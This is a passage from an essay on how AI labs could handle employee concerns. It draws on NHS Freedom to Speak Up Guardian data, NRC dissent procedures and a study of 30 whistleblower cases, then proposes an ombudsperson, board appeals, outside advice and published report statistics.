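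This is a useful model for lawful harm because it covers policy. NRC staff can argue that a policy is wrong without claiming that anyone broke it. However, regulators exist to protect the public, and their managers don't lose revenue when a dissenter wins.

### English hospitals

England's National Health Service (NHS) has the nearest thing to a single channel for every concern. Staff and managers at hospitals in Mid Staffordshire had known about dreadful care and failed to stop it. The scandal led to a review that recommended a new role, the Freedom to Speak Up Guardian. NHS trusts, which run hospitals, each had to appoint one by October 2016. Staff can bring guardians any concern, including patient safety, bullying and suggestions for improvement. A guardian listens, advises, takes the matter to someone who can deal with it and checks that the staff member gets a reply.

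The table uses the National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026). One case can count in several categories.

| Year | All cases | Patient safety or quality | Bullying or harassment | Worker safety or wellbeing | Inappropriate behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 7,087 | 2,266 (32.0%) | 3,206 (45.2%) | – | – |
| 2018/19 | 12,244 | 3,523 (28.8%) | 4,969 (40.6%) | – | – |
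| 2019/20 | 16,199 | 3,732 (23.0%) | 5,813 (35.9%) | – | – |
| 2020/21 | 20,388 | 3,668 (18.0%) | 6,131 (30.1%) | – | – |
| 2021/22 | 20,362 | 3,838 (18.8%) | 6,471 (31.8%) | 2,757 (13.5%) | – |
| 2022/23 | 25,209 | 4,893 (19.4%) | 5,491 (21.8%) | 6,955 (27.6%) | 7,608 (30.2%) |
| 2023/24 | 32,167 | 6,006 (18.7%) | 6,369 (19.8%) | 10,404 (32.3%) | 12,389 (38.5%) |
| 2024/25 | 38,158 | 6,796 (17.8%) | 7,011 (18.4%) | 14,171 (37.1%) | 15,130 (39.7%) |
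| 2025/26 | 37,770 | 6,618 (17.5%) | 6,507 (17.2%) | 15,367 (40.7%) | 15,602 (41.3%) |

These figures partly support the worry that routine complaints will swamp serious ones. Patient safety cases fell from almost a third of the total to just over a sixth, but their number nearly tripled, so the other complaints don't seem to have displaced them.

Volume should be less of a problem at a lab. NHS trusts employ roughly 1.5 million people, and their guardians received 33,609 cases in 2025/26, or about two for every 100 staff. At that rate, a lab with 5,000 employees would get about two a week, few enough for one person to read each on the day it arrived.

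The guardians' experience also supports the argument about classification. Martin, Chew and Dixon-Woods (2021), in *Uncovering, creating or constructing problems?*, interviewed 51 people, including ten guardians, in 2017 and 2018. Many concerns fitted no category. One guardian received "stuff that doesn't fit in boxes", and added that big scandals often begin with such anomalies. Some complaints that began as quarrels between colleagues turned out to affect patients. When one guardian asked a matron about problems on her ward, the matron was defensive at first, but after more than an hour she said nobody else had listened to her own concerns about it.

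Managers were less enthusiastic. Some wanted guardians to handle only serious matters and direct people elsewhere for the rest, and one wondered whether a full-time guardian would be "touting for business". They reasonably feared that staff would bypass managers who could have solved the problem. But a guardian who turned away every concern that didn't sound like patient safety would have missed some that did involve it.

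Some trusts do limit the role. *Speaking up*, an interview published by the GMC, which regulates British doctors, describes how guardians at Salford Royal take patient safety concerns that others have failed to resolve. The guardians don't investigate these concerns themselves, which keeps their workload manageable and lets them hold the investigators to account.

The argument that a single channel reveals patterns is weaker in practice, because somebody needs time to look for them. NIHR's *Freedom to Speak Up Guardians need more support, study finds* summarises a study in which researchers interviewed 87 guardians and then spent three months in six trusts. Many guardians did the job alongside another one and lacked the time to analyse what they heard. One said there was "just no time to think".

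It is hard to say whether guardians make hospitals safer, because no study described here compares patients' outcomes with and without them. The available evidence concerns staff. In 2025/26, 75.9% of the 10,387 people who gave feedback said they would speak up again, down from 85.3% in 2019/20. The true share could be lower, since people who had a bad experience may be less likely to give feedback. Guardians recorded signs that the person had suffered for speaking up in 2.9% of cases, compared with 5.1% in the first year.

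The staff survey in the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report* (2026) is more worrying. In 2025, 61.5% of NHS staff felt safe raising any concern, but only 47.6% believed their organisation would act on it. For concerns about unsafe clinical practice, the figures were 71.1% and 55.5%. The overall score for speaking up was the lowest in five years. The NHS has done better at making staff feel safe than at convincing them that speaking up is worthwhile, and research on silence at work suggests that removing fear is not enough.

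Guardians are still in place, but the national office that trained and supported them closed on 30 June 2026. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (2025), led by Penny Dash, had concluded that the office duplicated the work of hospitals and other providers. NHS England now supports the guardians and collects the figures, though in 2026/27 it will collect them only from trusts and regional health boards (NHS England, *The future of Freedom to Speak Up*). Experts told the Health Service Journal (2026) that the takeover would have a "chilling effect", because NHS England also helps to run the service that staff complain about. It is too early to know whether they were right.

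### Thirty whistleblowers

Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker approached the design question by studying people who blew the whistle. The cases in their *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* date from 1978 to 2020 and come from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American charity. They spent between an hour and a half and three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews and news reports.

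Half of the whistleblowers went first to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. In at least 40% of cases, the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act on the report. At least 87% seem to have had moral reasons for speaking. At least two-thirds of the cases involved organisations that had already had a whistleblower. This suggests that organisations don't reliably learn from the first one, though large organisations, which dominate the sample, would have several whistleblowers anyway.

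Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small, favours famous and American cases, and leaves out people who reported without success or kept quiet. Without those people, nobody can use it to work out what makes a report succeed. The study also did not compare reporting systems, so it can't show whether one channel works better than several.

Their ten recommendations are for a government office that would receive tips about breaches of AI rules. They include protection from retaliation, anonymous reporting, enough staff to sort through the tips, and rewards, perhaps above the 10% to 30% of penalties that American financial regulators pay. These would help with concern A and perhaps B, but not with C, where there would be no penalty and so no reward. One proposal, an advice body for people unsure whether they have seen a violation, could at least tell the researcher whether her concern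 was one before she took a risk.

### Four changes a lab could make

The first is an ombudsperson, an official who would take any concern from anyone, as hospital guardians do. Only the board should be able to appoint or dismiss this person, because someone whose bonus depends on the chief executive will hesitate to annoy them. An outsider would be more independent, but several guardians told Martin and colleagues that staff confided in them because they knew them and understood the work. A full-time employee who answers to the board seems a fair compromise. The lab would also need to decide in advance who must respond to each kind of concern and by when, as the study of 87 guardians recommended for hospitals.

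The ombudsperson should not be the only channel for concerns. Someone who finds evidence of immediate danger should still be able to call the safety team directly, and the ombudsperson should hear about it afterwards. This keeps the speed of a special channel and still lets the ombudsperson see patterns across concerns.

A lab could also give employees a right of appeal to a committee of the board, which OpenAI's policy lacks. Directors are part-time and can't rehear every argument about a product, so the lab might limit appeals to concerns about serious harm and require a written decision from executives first. The possibility of an appeal would give executives a reason to write that decision carefully. The weakness is that directors may already have approved the strategy the employee objects to.

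Insiders can already get outside advice through AIWI's Third Opinion service, which lets them anonymously question independent experts, chosen jointly with AIWI, without revealing confidential information. AIWI also connects people with lawyers and offers grants for their legal defence. An adviser could tell the companion researcher whether her evidence would convince a psychologist, which would help her more than another promise of confidentiality. But she would have to describe the problem in general terms, because OpenAI has dismissed staff for sharing sensitive information with outsiders. An adviser also cannot make the company act.

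The fourth change would be to publish annual counts of reports by category and outcome. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists data acquisition, testing before release and effects after release among the areas where the public knows too little about AI companies. These are roughly concerns B, A and C.

The hospital figures usefully separate categories of concern, but don't show how many cases led to a change, which is what staff most doubt. Adding a category can also make years hard to compare. Bullying fell from 31.8% of cases to 21.8% in the year that "inappropriate behaviour" first appeared in the figures, probably in part because some cases were relabelled. A lab should therefore keep its categories the same each year, include one for lawful harm, and report how often, in each category, the company changed its decision, kept it with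 reasons or failed to answer in time. A small lab might have to combine categories or years so that managers couldn't guess who had reported.

If a lab adopted only one of these, the appeal would probably help most with objections to lawful harm, since it is the only one that can overturn a decision. It would work much better if an ombudsperson brought cases to it and the lab published figures showing whether any appeals succeeded.

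### Concern C in the new system

Suppose a lab adopts all four and adds a review panel like the NRC's. The researcher writes to the ombudsperson about the companion. She doesn't have to call it a safety concern or name a broken rule. Within a week, the ombudsperson asks the executive in charge of the companion to explain in writing why the feature works as it does, and appoints three reviewers from outside the product team, one of them from the researcher's list.

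The panel has access to the usage data and considers whether the company should keep offering the feature in its present form. If the data are inconclusive, the panel can request a trial in which some users get a version that ends long conversations and encourages them to see friends. The trial compares their loneliness and usage with those of other users after two months. A senior executive who doesn't run the product then decides in writing. If the executive rejects the objection, the researcher can appeal to the board committee, and the case appears in the next annual figures under lawful harm.

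This could still fail before it starts, because the manager who controls her access to the data may have built the companion. The published figures might persuade her to try, but only after other people had already tried and succeeded.

The ombudsperson might then mistake her message for ordinary product feedback and pass it to the companion team. Guardians in hospitals found that complaints were often not what they first seemed, and an ombudsperson with 40 open cases will be tempted to accept the easiest interpretation. It would help if the ombudsperson could downgrade a concern only with the agreement of the person who raised it.

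Time is a harder problem, because a two-month trial may be too short to detect dependence, and a longer one leaves people using the feature in the meantime. The lab could switch the feature off while it waits, but if every objection had that effect, staff could halt almost any product by complaining. The panel would need the power to recommend a temporary limit, perhaps for teenagers or the heaviest users, when the early evidence was bad enough.

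Finally, the researcher's objection might fail even if everyone did their job. The trial could show that the gentler version makes users a little less lonely and cuts the time they spend with the companion by a third. The executive could decide that adults are entitled to the version they prefer, and the directors could agree, knowing that a competitor sells a more seductive companion. The researcher would have a written answer, and the public would see one more case in which the company kept its decision. If she then took the trial results to a newspaper, no whistleblower law in California would protect her.
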